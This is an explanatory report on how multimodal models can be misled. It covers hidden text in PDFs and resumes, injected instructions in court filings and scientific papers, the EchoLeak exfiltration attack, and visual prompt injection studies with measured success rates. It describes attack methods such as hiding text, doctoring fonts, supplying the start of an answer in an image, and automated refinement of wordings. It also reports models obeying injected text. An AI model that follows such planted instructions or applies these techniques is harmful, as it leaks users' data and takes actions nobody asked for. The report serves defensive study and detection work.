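# Security risks of multimodal models in document processing, robotics and content screening

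## How multimodal models read documents, scenes and user uploads

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images as well as text. Researchers call it a vision-language model (VLM) when its output is text. Companies use multimodal models to read invoices and contracts, to interpret footage from robot and car cameras, and to decide which pictures may appear on a platform. In each job, an outsider shapes part of the input. A supplier writes the invoice, a passer-by can hang a sign in front of the camera, and a stranger chooses the picture to upload. Security researchers call this untrusted input, meaning any document, image or scene that someone other than the operator or user can shape. Such input becomes dangerous when the model's reading of it triggers a payment, a movement or a publication before anyone has checked that reading.

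### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on short units of text called tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers called a vector. It writes by repeatedly estimating which token is likely to come next, given all the tokens so far. To add images, designers have to turn pixels into vectors that the language model can process in the same way. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book, divides a multimodal model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. A widely used kind of encoder cuts the image into a grid of small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a vector. It then updates each vector using the others, so that each one describes its patch in the context of the whole image. A further step maps these vectors into the language model's vector space, where they serve as visual tokens.

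The encoder in Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels and divides it into 4,096 patches (64 rows of 64), each 14 pixels wide. The model then pools every sixteen patches into one, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026, *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*). A page of small print therefore arrives as 256 vectors, unless the software has first cut the page into several images. Because these vectors are not letters or words, the model has to recover the wording from them, just as it recovers the colour of a car or the shape of a hand.

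The visual tokens then join the text tokens in one sequence. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes this as ordinary language modelling over a single stream, except that some tokens come from images and the model generates only text. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* gives a small example using PaliGemma 2, another open Google model. The input is a photograph of a red traffic light and a question asking whether to stop or go. The software places the question's tokens after the image's tokens, and the language model processes the whole sequence and outputs one more token, "stop".

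### Why the sequence has no reliable chain of command

In a working product, the model's input sequence contains the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, any attached files and whatever the software has fetched. The model should follow some of this content as instructions and treat the rest only as information. Developers mark the parts with role tags, special tokens that show whether a part came from the system, the user or a tool, and they train the model to rank these sources. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company gives each instruction an authority level for settling conflicts. Researchers call such a ranking an instruction hierarchy.

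Models learn this ranking in training, but nothing enforces it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases. A programmer can write a database query so that the engine never executes a customer's entry as a command. A language model offers no such guarantee, because it uses everything in the sequence to predict the next token.

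Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the style of a passage can outweigh its role tags in a model's internal states. They trained simple classifiers on those states while the model processed identical text under different role tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. Then they placed an entire conversation inside user tags, including passages in the style a model uses for its own reasoning. The classifiers still identified those passages as the model's reasoning, with an average probability of 85%, against 2% for user text.

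That experiment used text. For images, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, gave six VLMs pairs of instructions that no answer could satisfy together, such as replying in French and replying in German. One instruction was typed and the other appeared as words in an image. Given an image instruction alone, the models followed it almost every time. Given both, they followed the typed one more often, by a factor of 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 300 for Kimi-K2.6. Zhang and colleagues attribute this preference to developers using mostly typed examples to teach models to follow instructions. The preference may offer some defence against instructions in images, but they found that further training on harmless image instructions erodes it. Developers can also train models deliberately in the instruction hierarchy, but Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026), in *Seeing Through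 Conflicts*, found that this training carries over only partly to images when all the examples are text.

### Agents and tool calls

How much a corrupted reading matters depends on how the output is used. A chatbot's mistake stays on the screen until someone acts on it. An agent is a model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as those for sending email, editing files or making payments. Each tool call is a structured output that software executes as an action. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a contract in which the application lists the available operations and the form their inputs must take, the model emits a request in that form, and software runs it and adds the result to the conversation. The model then produces another request or a final message, and the loop continues until the task ends or it reaches a turn limit.

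When an agent fetches an email, the email becomes part of the input from which the model generates its next tool call, so anyone who can send that email can try to influence the call. Prompt injection is untrusted input that makes a model follow an outsider's instruction instead of doing the user's task. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it agent hijacking when the target is an agent and the result is a harmful action. The software that receives the tool call can check that a payment request contains a valid account number, but a request that came from the user can look identical to one that came from a line in an attachment.

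### A document parser that feeds an agent

Many agents depend on a parser, a program or model that turns a document into text, tables and other data. A PDF often holds its wording both as the visible page and as a text layer, the stored characters that a computer can search and copy, and the two may not match. The simplest parser extracts the text layer. A scan may not have one, in which case it needs optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads characters from an image. According to *Unlimited OCR Works* (2026), traditional OCR systems first run a detection model to find the elements of a page and then pass each block to recognition models. *GutenOCR* (2026) contrasts such systems with OCR-free models, which convert a page's pixels directly into text or markup.

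Some products combine these routes. Anthropic's *PDF support* explains that the company's system converts every page into an image and supplies the extracted text next to it. This helps with charts and layout, but it also lets an attacker reach the model through either the image or the extracted text, and a person looking at the page may never see that text.

*ParseBench* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents have changed the standard for document parsing from "good enough to read" to "reliable enough to act on." Its example is a contract's interest rate of 2.0% that a parser transcribes as 0.2%. A person might question that figure, but a downstream financial model will use it.

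The successor benchmark, *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested 44 parser configurations on 4,317 pages from 2,645 documents, including insurance filings, financial statements and government forms. It scored text, formatting, tables, charts, forms and visual grounding (locating each extracted item on the page). Older metrics reward overall similarity, so a wrong digit on a long page barely lowers the score. For most of these dimensions, the new score is min(*m*, *c*), where *m* measures how much of the content the parser recovered and *c* is a cap that starts at 1 and falls with the penalty for each detected error. The cap is meant to take at least ten points out of 100 off an otherwise correct page for one critical error, such as a changed amount or a value under the wrong column heading.

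The best specialised parser scored 90.1 overall, the best general-purpose VLM 85.7 and the best open-weight model 77.1. Scores varied most on charts, from 1.2 to 92.6, partly because several systems by default describe a chart without extracting its data. On one page, Mistral OCR 4.1 produced a percentage table that the document does not contain. That output scored 98.6 on the older metric, the same as a faithful one, and 58.7 on the new metric. The ranking should be treated with some caution because LlamaIndex, the company that built the benchmark, sells the winning parser and used its own judgement to set the severity of each error. Those concerns do not as easily explain why every system fell short of a perfect score, even on ordinary documents that nobody had altered to mislead a parser. An operator who finds a wrong figure in the output cannot tell from the figure alone whether the parser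 made a mistake or the sender caused the error deliberately.

In document processing, the sender controls the model's input. This may be a supplier, an insurance claimant, a job applicant or anyone who edited the file on its way. A user who opens the document sees the visible page but not the text layer, and in an automated workflow perhaps nobody opens it. The model's output can lead an agent to approve a claim, change a record or send money. The operator decides how soon a person can intervene. If the agent has to wait for approval, someone can stop the action beforehand, provided the approval screen shows enough to reveal the problem. Otherwise, the problem may go unnoticed until an accountant checks the records at the end of the month.

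### A robot or vehicle that acts on its camera feed

Many people can change part of a street or warehouse floor, but no single person creates the whole scene. NVIDIA points out that real attackers seldom control a whole image and can more often alter part of an object in view. This makes their work harder, because whatever they print or paint has to succeed despite shadows, camera noise and changes of position. Other people on the street can see the same sign or sticker as the camera, but they may find nothing odd in it, and most don't know that a machine is about to act on it.

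In some machines, a VLM describes the scene in words and separate software plans the route. A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, without a written answer that someone could inspect first. A collision, unlike some mistaken payments, can't be reversed, and a safety driver or a worker beside a stop button may have a second or two to prevent one. A machine working alone has no one nearby to stop it.

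### A model that allows or blocks uploads

Platforms also use models to screen what users upload before the public sees it. Sansoterra and colleagues name several models built to detect or filter unsafe content, including Llama Guard 3 Vision and LlavaGuard. Unlike someone standing in front of a robot, a person who uploads a picture controls every pixel the model receives, and may be able to try again with an altered version after each refusal.

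Platforms automate image screening in large part to spare people from doing it, so usually only the uploader has seen an image before the model decides whether to publish or block it. Any human review comes after that decision has taken effect. If the model wrongly allows an image, the audience sees it immediately, and moderators learn of it when someone complains. If it wrongly blocks one, only the uploader knows and has to appeal.

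### Three faults, and how they differ from a jailbreak

Outsiders can corrupt how a model reads its input in ways that call for different defences. One way is to plant an instruction that the model obeys. David C describes a recruiter whose system scores CVs against a list of requirements. A candidate hides a line in the file telling the system to approve the application, and the model approves it. This is called prompt injection, or visual prompt injection when the instruction is part of an image.

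Suppose the candidate instead hides a line listing a degree he never earned. The model follows the recruiter's instructions but reaches the wrong conclusion because it treats the false line as evidence. This is data injection, in which hidden false content changes the model's conclusion without containing an instruction. It would work even on a model that ignored every command in every document, and a filter that looks for commands would not detect it.

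An attacker can make a model misperceive an image without adding any text to it. In NVIDIA's demonstration, small changes to the pixels of a red traffic light led PaliGemma 2 to answer "go", although a person would still see a red light. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example. The attacker in this case had complete access to the model, which many real attackers do not have. On the road, misperceiving a sign can closely resemble relying on a false one. A car that correctly reads a counterfeit speed-limit sign is relying on false information, whereas a car that reads 80 on a genuine sign, doctored so that people still read 30, has misperceived it.

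In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and asks a model for content that its developer has forbidden, perhaps by putting the request in a picture. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) sorts 65 studies by the attacker's goal. Of these, 21 concern jailbreaks and other failures of safety training, 20 concern wrong outputs, 14 concern control over the model's behaviour and 11 concern the poisoning of training data, with one study counted in two groups. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a sensible defence against jailbreaks. It helps much less with a hijacked agent, whose action may be as ordinary as forwarding a file and is wrong only because the user never asked for it.

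This distinction can be less clear in upload screening because the person who submits the picture is a user of the platform. But the platform's operator is the one using the model to screen uploads, so the uploader is in the same position as the candidate with the doctored CV.

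## Documents that carry hidden instructions or false data

Unless it is a scan, a PDF stores a page as drawing commands rather than as a picture. These commands specify the characters and their font, size, colour and position. A viewer carries out the commands to produce the page a person reads. A text extractor collects the characters from the same commands, usually without checking whether they are visible. Assistive technology also relies on this text, as Howard (2026) notes in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*.

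The gap between a PDF's text layer and its rendered page is older than language models. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, trace it to PDF Mirage, a 2017 attack in which online services extracted one text while readers saw another. They also cite research showing that even the visible page can vary between PDF viewers.

### How text disappears from the page

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) catalogues ways to hide text in documents. The most common is to make the text transparent or the same colour as its background. An attacker can also shrink text until it looks like a thin line, or put it where readers won't see it, such as beyond the edge of the page or behind a picture. In a PDF, text can also be hidden in a layer that is switched off. Murray reports that a common extraction tool skips such a layer, while ChatGPT could still read it. An operator who checks a file with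 one parser therefore can't be sure what another will pass to the model.

Font mapping links each character code in a document to the shape that appears on the page. Like the other methods, a doctored font can add words that a reader can't see, in this case by linking their codes to blank shapes. It can also link codes to the wrong shapes, so that the page shows one thing and the extractor returns another. Most of these tricks have equivalents in HTML, the format of web pages and many emails.

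### Instructions, evidence and the cases in between

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) divide hidden text into instruction injection, meaning commands to the model, and data injection, which here means professional details meant to influence keyword matching and scoring. They count both as prompt injection, although the term more often implies an instruction.

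Hidden keywords in a resume seem to be a clear case of data injection, since a list of programming languages contains no instructions, but the list may be true. The reviewers in the resume study asked whether text was invisible and looked like a deliberate attempt to manipulate screening. They did not assess whether it was true. Some applicants had pasted in the requirements from a job advertisement, which are not claims about the applicant. Such text is objectionable partly because the recruiter can't see what the score is based on, even if every word is accurate.

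Grammar does not always show whether hidden text is an instruction or false data. Some resumes contained a hidden statement that the applicant had already passed the screening stage. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues class this as an instruction attack because it imitates the end of the model's task. But the statement is phrased as a fact, and it could mislead a model that does not treat it as an instruction.

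Invisible text meant for software is, by itself, weak evidence of an attack. A PDF may contain a description of a chart for blind readers, and a scanned contract often has an invisible layer of recognised words so that people can search it. The words behind a scan are easy to check because they should match those on the page. A chart description has no visible text to compare it with, so a checker would have to read the chart itself to notice a false figure.

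In an experiment published in November 2026, Howard gave Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Both versions showed five questions and an optional challenge. The text layer of the second also contained a sixth algebra problem, a request that the AI identify its provider and version, and a request involving a cryptographic signature. Neither assistant followed the identity or signature requests, but both solved the sixth problem. Claude noted that the problem was in the text layer and not on the printed page. Codex wrote that it was treating notes addressed to an AI as document content, then solved the problem anyway.

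Whether this was a mistake depends on what the user meant by "the quiz". The sixth problem was part of the file, but if the user meant only the page that a student would see, someone had secretly added to the assignment. The problem is worded as a command, as quiz questions usually are, but it contains nothing false and does not conflict with the user's request; it only adds work. The extra work is harmless in algebra, but an agent told to pay every invoice listed in a file would face the same ambiguity if the list had an invisible extra line. Howard ran each assistant once on each version and could not see how either processed the PDF, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

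### Hidden text in 196,682 resumes

Most evidence of hidden text in real documents comes from isolated incidents. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched for hidden text in 196,682 anonymised resumes from hireEZ, a recruitment platform. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019. The main detector flagged 2,030 resumes, about 1% of the total (1.19% of the first set and 0.91% of the second).

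Data injection, which involves no instruction, accounted for 90.5% of the flagged resumes in the first set and 95.7% in the second. Its most common form was a hidden list of skills. Of the few applicants who used instructions, about 60% combined several techniques and about 28% wrote a simple directive. None used the seemingly nonsensical strings that academic researchers produce by optimising text against a particular model.

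Applicants may have good reason to prefer hiding data to hiding instructions. Many screening systems first sort a resume into fields such as skills and education, then match those fields against the job. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that a hidden skill can pass straight into the right field, whereas a hidden instruction may be lost during parsing. This would also explain why hiding data is older than screening by language models. Applicants were hiding keywords in 2019, when their likely target was an ordinary keyword search.

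In the longer-running set, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the other set, it fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to 1.0% in late 2025. These rates peaked in 2024 and then fell, although the paper's abstract describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years. The estimated number of such resumes in the matching product kept growing because total applications grew faster than the rate fell.

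### What the two detectors found

The main detector, the Hybrid Cascade Detector (HCD), first uses rules to pick out text in the file that a person probably couldn't see. The rules rely on measurements of each piece of text, including its size, its contrast with the background and how much ink it leaves on the rendered page. The language model GPT-5 then judges whether each piece picked out is an attempt at manipulation or an accident, such as a fragment of a watermark. Only about 2% of resumes reach this second stage.

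The other detector, the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer (VDA), gives a VLM the page images and all the extracted text, and prompts it to identify words missing from the images. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues compared the detectors on 62,029 resumes that both had processed successfully, and checked samples by hand.

| Which detector raised a flag | Resumes | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
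| Both | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| HCD only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| VDA only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. If the hand-checked shares hold for each whole group, HCD correctly flagged 517 + (0.6 × 276) = 682.6 cases out of 793, a precision of 86.1%, and VDA correctly flagged 517 + 41 = 558 out of 602, or 92.7%. VDA took 24.8 seconds and cost 1.3 cents per resume, compared with 1.35 seconds and 0.01 cents for HCD. VDA also timed out on some long files and sometimes reported that plainly visible text was missing.

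Zhang, Jiang and colleagues call their 1% figure a conservative lower bound, which is slightly too strong because about one in seven HCD flags was a false alarm. HCD flagged 1.28% of the 62,029 resumes. Removing the estimated false alarms and adding the 41 cases that only VDA caught leaves about 724 genuine cases, or 1.17%, so the known errors nearly cancel out. The number of cases that both detectors missed is much less certain. Finding none in a sample of 100 is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a miss rate of up to about 3%, more than double the measured prevalence.

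The study can't show whether hidden text got anyone an interview. The records did not include hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to test attacks on live screening systems.

### Why the wording is not enough

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 resumes, of which 100 had confirmed injections. PromptGuard found 5% of those 100 and PromptArmor found 7%. DataSentinel found 87%, but fewer than 1% of its flags were correct. These programs look for text that resembles an attack, but a hidden list of skills reads like an ordinary one, except that a person looking at the page can't see it.

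Murray's tool, PhantomLint, looks for hidden prompts by comparing a document's extracted text with what is visible on the page. It checks only passages that are close in meaning to a short list of typical attack phrases. For each one, it renders that part of the page as an image, runs OCR on it and reports any extracted words that the OCR did not find. This works however the text was hidden. PhantomLint caught the hidden prompt in all 26 documents that Murray built to cover different hiding methods, including a doctored font. It also caught all 113 hidden prompts in a collection of real documents, mostly CVs and preprints, and correctly ignored six documents whose prompts were visible. Across 3,257 papers accepted by ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, it raised three false alarms (about 0.092%).

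Murray found many of the real documents by searching the web for phrases much like those on the tool's own list, which makes the tool's perfect score on them less impressive. Hidden text with unfamiliar wording might never trigger the OCR check, and the tool would probably miss most data injection for the same reason.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian built the CrackedPDFs benchmark to test whether detectors recognise hidden instructions or rely on accidental traces of how the test files were made. It has 29,322 PDFs derived from 4,983 base documents, including handouts, memos, forms and invoices. Hidden instructions appear in 9,774 of the PDFs, and the rest are clean originals or harmless variants of the same documents. The variants are meant to expose detectors that react to those traces. No document has versions in both the training and test data.

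The test set held 973 injected files and 1,946 harmless ones. The main score, F1, combines precision with recall, the share of injected files that a detector finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Given only the extracted text, PromptGuard found about a quarter of the injected files and scored 0.390. Models that used only the structure of the PDF, such as its fonts and text positions, scored 0.502 and 0.651. A hybrid that combined structure with the extracted text scored 0.960 and missed two injected files. It gave the injected file a higher score than its harmless variant in all 973 pairs.

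A simple word-frequency model did even better, with a perfect score, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian rightly discount this result because the model had learned to spot markers and stock phrases that the benchmark's generator put into the hidden text. They stripped the known markers from the hybrid's input. As a further check, they retrained the hybrid on randomly shuffled labels, and its F1 fell to 0.500, as it should if the real labels carry information.

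Even the hybrid might perform poorly in ordinary use. It wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless files, or 4%. At that rate, an operator screening 10,000 resumes, 1% of them with hidden text, would get about 400 false alarms along with 100 genuine cases. Real documents could produce more or fewer false alarms, since every file in the benchmark is a synthetic single page. The hybrid also failed on one method that was not in its training data, which spreads the hidden message through the text as an acrostic. For that method, it ranked the injected file above its harmless partner only 42.4% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

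PromptGuard's low score supports the paper's main practical advice to inspect a PDF before converting it to plain text. Conversion discards the colours, positions and fonts, so a filter applied afterwards can judge only the wording, which may be the least suspicious part of the file.

### Scientific papers and court filings

In 2025, some authors hid instructions in their scientific papers, hoping that reviewers would leave the reading to an AI. Murray cites a report of 18 preprints with such text, which typically asked for a favourable review. The organisers of ICML 2025 found similar instructions in papers they had originally accepted. PhantomLint found none in the accepted papers available later, perhaps because the authors had removed them or because the tool missed them.

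One paper that Murray found contained hidden text instructing any reviewing model to include a particular phrase, so that the authors could tell if a reviewer had used AI. Like the attacks, this depended on a model obeying an instruction that its user couldn't see.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian cite two later tests, *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* and *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, as evidence that hidden text can change an AI reviewer's scores, decisions and written comments. They do not give the size of the effect. It is also unclear how many reviewers in 2025 gave doctored papers to a model and relied on the answer.

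On 24 July 2026, a man representing himself in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a Connecticut lawsuit, filed a motion with tiny white text at the beginning and end. According to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), the text instructed any AI reading the document to agree with the motion and treat an earlier ruling against him as an error. Judge Walter Spader, who was working from paper, noticed odd white space. On 31 July he ordered the plaintiff to explain it and warned him about concealed text. The plaintiff hid more messages in later filings, including one on the morning of the 4 August hearing.

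The plaintiff said that he had been auditing the court's AI systems and that the later messages were jokes. Spader did not believe the first explanation. The instruction had no effect on any ruling because the court does not use AI to review filings. However, Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the judge's view that "the wrong lies in the attempt". Spader compared the hidden text to a private communication with the court that the other side cannot answer. On 6 August he withdrew the plaintiff's permission to file electronically and required him to file on paper, but the case could continue.

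404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (2026) describes a quick test of whether the trick would have worked on a court that did use AI. Reporters gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the motion and, when asked about hidden instructions, said it had noticed and ignored one. This is weak evidence of resistance, since the reporters describe no comparison with a copy without the hidden instruction, and a model's account of why it reached an answer may be wrong.

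Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* describes two cases of text hidden in documents that AI systems read. In May 2026, a Brazilian labour court found that two lawyers had hidden an instruction to its AI system, Galileu. The system flagged the passage before the model processed it, and the court fined the lawyers 10% of the amount in dispute, about US$16,000. In December 2025, security researchers demonstrated an attack on Vincent, the assistant in the vLex legal research service. They hid text in a document and disguised it as a quotation from a witness. When the user asked for the document's quotations, Vincent reproduced the text, and a fake login screen appeared over the chat window. The model could cause harm by doing what the user asked because the service's software did not treat the copied quotation as plain text. vLex has since fixed the flaw.

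### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and the company files they can open. *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2026) explains that Microsoft's search index includes hidden text in emails and their attachments, so Copilot can use that text when it answers a later question. An attacker needs only an employee's email address to plant such text, not access to Copilot.

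*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the EchoLeak attack, which the security group Aim Labs reported privately to Microsoft in January 2025. An outsider sends an email to an employee. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material. The email's text causes Copilot to put confidential details in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically tries to load the image, which sends the details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

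The attack had to get past a classifier for injected instructions, a filter that removes outside links and a restriction on where images may come from. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published it in June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, which is true in the sense that it worked on a commercial product, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer.

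In Reddy and Gujral's account, the instructions they call hidden were disguised mainly by their wording. The email avoided the classifier because it was phrased as an ordinary business request to its human recipient. An employee could have read the whole message and seen nothing addressed to an AI. Microsoft's defences against such attacks (2025) include fixed rules that block known methods of data theft, which can help even after a model has followed an attacker's instruction.

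### What reading only the rendered page would change

One remedy is to remove the text layer and give the model only an image of each page. Text that exactly matches its background, lies beyond the page edge or sits in a switched-off layer would not reach the model. A doctored font would not help the attacker either, because the model would receive the same shapes that a person sees. This remedy would have removed Howard's sixth problem and probably most of the hidden skills in the hireEZ resumes. The Connecticut sanction has a similar effect, since a paper filing has no text layer until someone scans it.

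A parser that reads a document's text layer generally captures every character whatever its colour or size. Harris Beach Murtha, a law firm, states that OCR does too, but OCR works from pixels and cannot recognise pure white letters on a white page. Murray found, however, that Tesseract, an OCR program, could read almost-white text that people miss, and had to blur low-contrast areas before running it. The Connecticut plaintiff told 404 Media that light grey text could survive on a paper filing that the court later scans.

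Rendering a document as an image also does not help when the misleading text is visible, because the model can still read a false degree claim or a printed instruction in the image. EchoLeak's email could have worked as a picture if the model could read it. An attacker may not need to hide anything in a workflow where nobody opens the file.

One drawback is that the model loses chart descriptions written for accessibility. It also has to recognise every digit from pixels, and even the best parsers in ParseBench-2 made mistakes doing this. The operator loses evidence that someone tried to hide text, which a recruiter or judge would presumably want to see.

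An operator can avoid that last loss by taking the content from the rendered page and keeping the text layer for comparison. VDA already makes this comparison. Checking 10,000 resumes with it would cost about $134 at the cost and error rates that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured, excluding the long files on which it timed out. VDA would send roughly 97 resumes to a person for review, including about seven false alarms.

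## Instructions written inside images

A model that receives a document only as page images can still follow instructions written in them. This is called visual prompt injection, and it can also happen with a screenshot of a web page, a diagram in a code repository or a photo posted in a chat.

Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found in *Repeat-After-Me* that, under realistic conditions, attacking a model through an image is much harder than photographing a typed command, even though current models read printed text well. In their setting, the attacker controls only the image, cannot see the model's weights, and wants a specific harmful output, while the user has asked a real question about the image.

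### Why reading the words is not enough

In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent GPT-4-turbo photographs containing an instruction to output a particular word, with no accompanying question. Conspicuous text succeeded 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the wording, and the best camouflaged version succeeded 64% of the time. These figures are weak evidence about agents in use, which nearly always have a task from the user. When a typed instruction conflicts with one in an image, models tend to follow the typed one. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may treat words in an image as content to report on.

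A harmful tool call also has to be exact. A sentence describing the call does not execute it, and one misspelt function name or argument can make it fail.

Secret weights make the attack harder still, because the attacker can't use them to calculate how each pixel affects the output. The attacker can instead build the image on an open model and hope that it also works on the target, which is called transfer. Transfer is common when the aim is only to make a model misperceive an object, but Chen and colleagues did not see it for exact outputs. They tentatively attribute this to the number of possible outputs. A classifier with *K* labels has *K* possible outputs, whereas a model with a vocabulary of *N* tokens has *N*^*L* possible outputs of length *L*. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a 20-token call is one of 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible sequences. This count exaggerates the problem, since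 almost all of those sequences are gibberish that no model would write, but steering a model to one exact sequence probably still depends on details that differ between models.

### Earlier attempts

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) used the weights of LLaVA, an open VLM, to craft images that controlled its output. Their program adjusted a picture's pixels step by step to make the output they wanted more probable across thousands of different user questions. The resulting images contained no legible instruction and could look almost unchanged to a person. With the pixel changes limited in size, the images made LLaVA produce a chosen sentence in up to 100% of tests and copy the user's input into an email command in up to 96%.

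The image had a 0% success rate on a model that wasn't used to build it. Bailey and colleagues then built one image using two models together. It worked 99.8% of the time on one and 80.6% on the other, but never on a third model.

Two later papers changed the attack's goal or setting. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) described images that make a model express a chosen sentiment or point of view while still answering questions about the picture. *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) confined the altered pixels to an area such as an advertising slot on a web page, which is all that a merchant or advertiser would control. This attack still requires the model's weights, which is a reasonable assumption for an agent built on an open model but rules out the main commercial agents.

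*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tests instructions written in ordinary language instead of calculated pixel changes. Its 306 test cases place these instructions in pop-ups, messages and emails on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client. Agents that controlled a whole computer through screenshots completed the attacker's task in up to 51% of cases on a given platform. Agents confined to a browser did so in up to 100% of cases, but they could also read the instructions in the pages' HTML, so that figure does not measure the effect of images alone. A warning in the system prompt made no significant difference.

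Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more likely to attempt the attacker's task when it resembled the user's task. It did so 97% of the time when the user asked it to reply to emails, but only 17% of the time when the user asked for a summary. An agent that is already writing and sending messages has to deviate less from its task to send one more.

Chen and colleagues tried this plain-language approach on newer models, with document questions unrelated to the attacker's goal. The approach forced a tool call in 0% of tests on Claude Opus 4.7, 9% on GPT-5.5 and 18% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of three methods that alter pixels using open models, two never succeeded and the third succeeded in at most 10% of tests. The drop from the 2025 figures is presumably due partly to better models and partly to the unrelated questions.

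### Supplying the start of the answer

Chen and colleagues exploit the fact that each token a model writes depends on the tokens before it. Their image shows the start of the answer the attacker wants and includes an instruction to begin with that text, rather than an argument for abandoning the user's question. For a tool call, the attacker knows the whole output and can show it. The attacker doesn't know the private data, so to extract it, the image supplies an opening that the data would naturally complete. The model can follow the instruction and then answer the user's question too.

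Researchers have automated the refinement of these instructions. One language model proposes new wordings, software adds each one to the page, the target model responds, and another language model scores how close the response came to the goal. The best wording becomes the starting point for the next round, and the process stops when one succeeds or after about 1,600 attempts. Chen and colleagues also kept a library of wordings that had worked before. None of this requires access to the target's weights.

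The tests used 100 pages from DocVQA, a collection of questions about document images, and paired each page with a genuine user question. In the privacy test, the system prompt contained a synthetic personal profile, with details such as health conditions and financial events, and an instruction not to reveal it. In the tool test, the model had a tool it was supposed to call only if the user's request explicitly required it. An attack counted as successful only if the model's call matched the attacker's function name and arguments exactly.

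| Model | Private data leaked | Tool call, plain-language instruction | Tool call, start of answer, no refinement | Tool call, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 0% | 4% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 9% | 6% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 18% | 32% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 24% | 78% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100% | 0% | 41% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 82% | 1% | 29% | 85% |

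Showing the start of the answer raised the average rate of forced tool calls across the six models from 8.7% to 31.7%. Adding the library raised it to 50.8%, though that figure may be inflated because the library had grown during attacks on the same tasks. Refinement raised it to 76.7%. Nearly all of the method's success on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 came from refinement, since the library without refinement reached only 6% on each.

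The 47% is the share of pages for which at least one of up to 1,600 attempts worked, not the chance that any single image works. But an attacker who can query the model freely needs only one success and can then send the image that worked. With 100 pages tested, the figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

The leak rates are higher, but a leak does harm only when the data reaches someone who shouldn't have it. If the model prints private details in a reply that only the user sees, the attacker gains nothing. The attacker needs the reply to appear where they can see it, such as in a shared channel, or needs a second flaw that carries the data out, as in EchoLeak.

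Refinement also works best when the attacker can test against the target model and a question close to the real one. Chen and colleagues found that images refined on Claude Opus 4.7 forced the tool call in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper says 46% of the successful Claude attacks carried over to Gemini, but that figure matches 39% divided by the 85% success rate of a direct attack. When they moved a refined wording to another page with another question, it worked 30% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini. Plain English wording therefore transfers between models far better than altered pixels do.

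A person could often have caught the attack by looking at the page. As the added text faded into its background, the attack's success rate fell from 47% to zero on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the easiest model to mislead, it stayed at 77% or above, even when the text was faint enough that a reader might miss it.

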